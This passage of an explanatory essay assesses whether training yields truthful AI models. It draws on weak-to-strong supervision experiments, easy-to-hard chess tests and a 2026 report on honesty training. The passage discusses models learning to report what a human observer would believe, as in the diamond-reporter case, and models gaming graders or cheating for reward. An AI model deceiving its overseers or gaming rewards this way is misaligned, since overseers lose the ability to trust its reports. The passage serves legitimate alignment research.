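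Several results from Burns and colleagues support this. Students trained on a weak model's labels often became more accurate at first and only later began to learn its mistakes, as one would expect if the truth comes first. The researchers also showed models five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, without changing any weights. For the largest models, this worked about as well on many tasks as further training on true labels, so the models must already have had the knowledge, and it must have been fairly easy to bring out.

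The models may have been trained on so much human writing that they had in effect seen the right answers before. The image-recognition test partly addresses this concern, because the students had learned from images without labels and still recovered 58% of the gap in one case and 42% in another.

The researchers also strengthened the effect by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisors and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student matched the truth better than it matched its training labels. But the method relies on the student's confident predictions being true. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, students trained this way recovered only about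 5% of the gap on average.

That failure shows the weakness in the optimists' argument. Pretraining on human writing also teaches a model what people believe, what fools them and how they describe their mistakes. A concept such as "what a person watching this video would think" may be as easy for the model to use as "what happened to the diamond", especially when the truth involves something no human has described.

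Correct labels on easy questions don't fully solve this either. Burns and colleagues trained models only on chess puzzles that people find easy, each labelled with the right move. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. Large models were better at going from easy to hard problems on language tasks. The test resembles the plan for the diamond, where the owners train the reporter on cases they understand and hope it will be right about the others, although a wrong chess move isn't a lie.

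More recent evidence suggests that developers can push models towards honesty directly. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits into a model's broader training, using realistic situations that put those traits under pressure. The model became measurably more truthful and did better on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. The improvement extended well beyond the situations in the training data, as the optimists would hope. But because OpenAI rewarded good behaviour, the result doesn't support the claim in step 5 that training favours truthful answers because they need less computation. A model that had learned to look for what its graders reward might also do well on many of the same tests.
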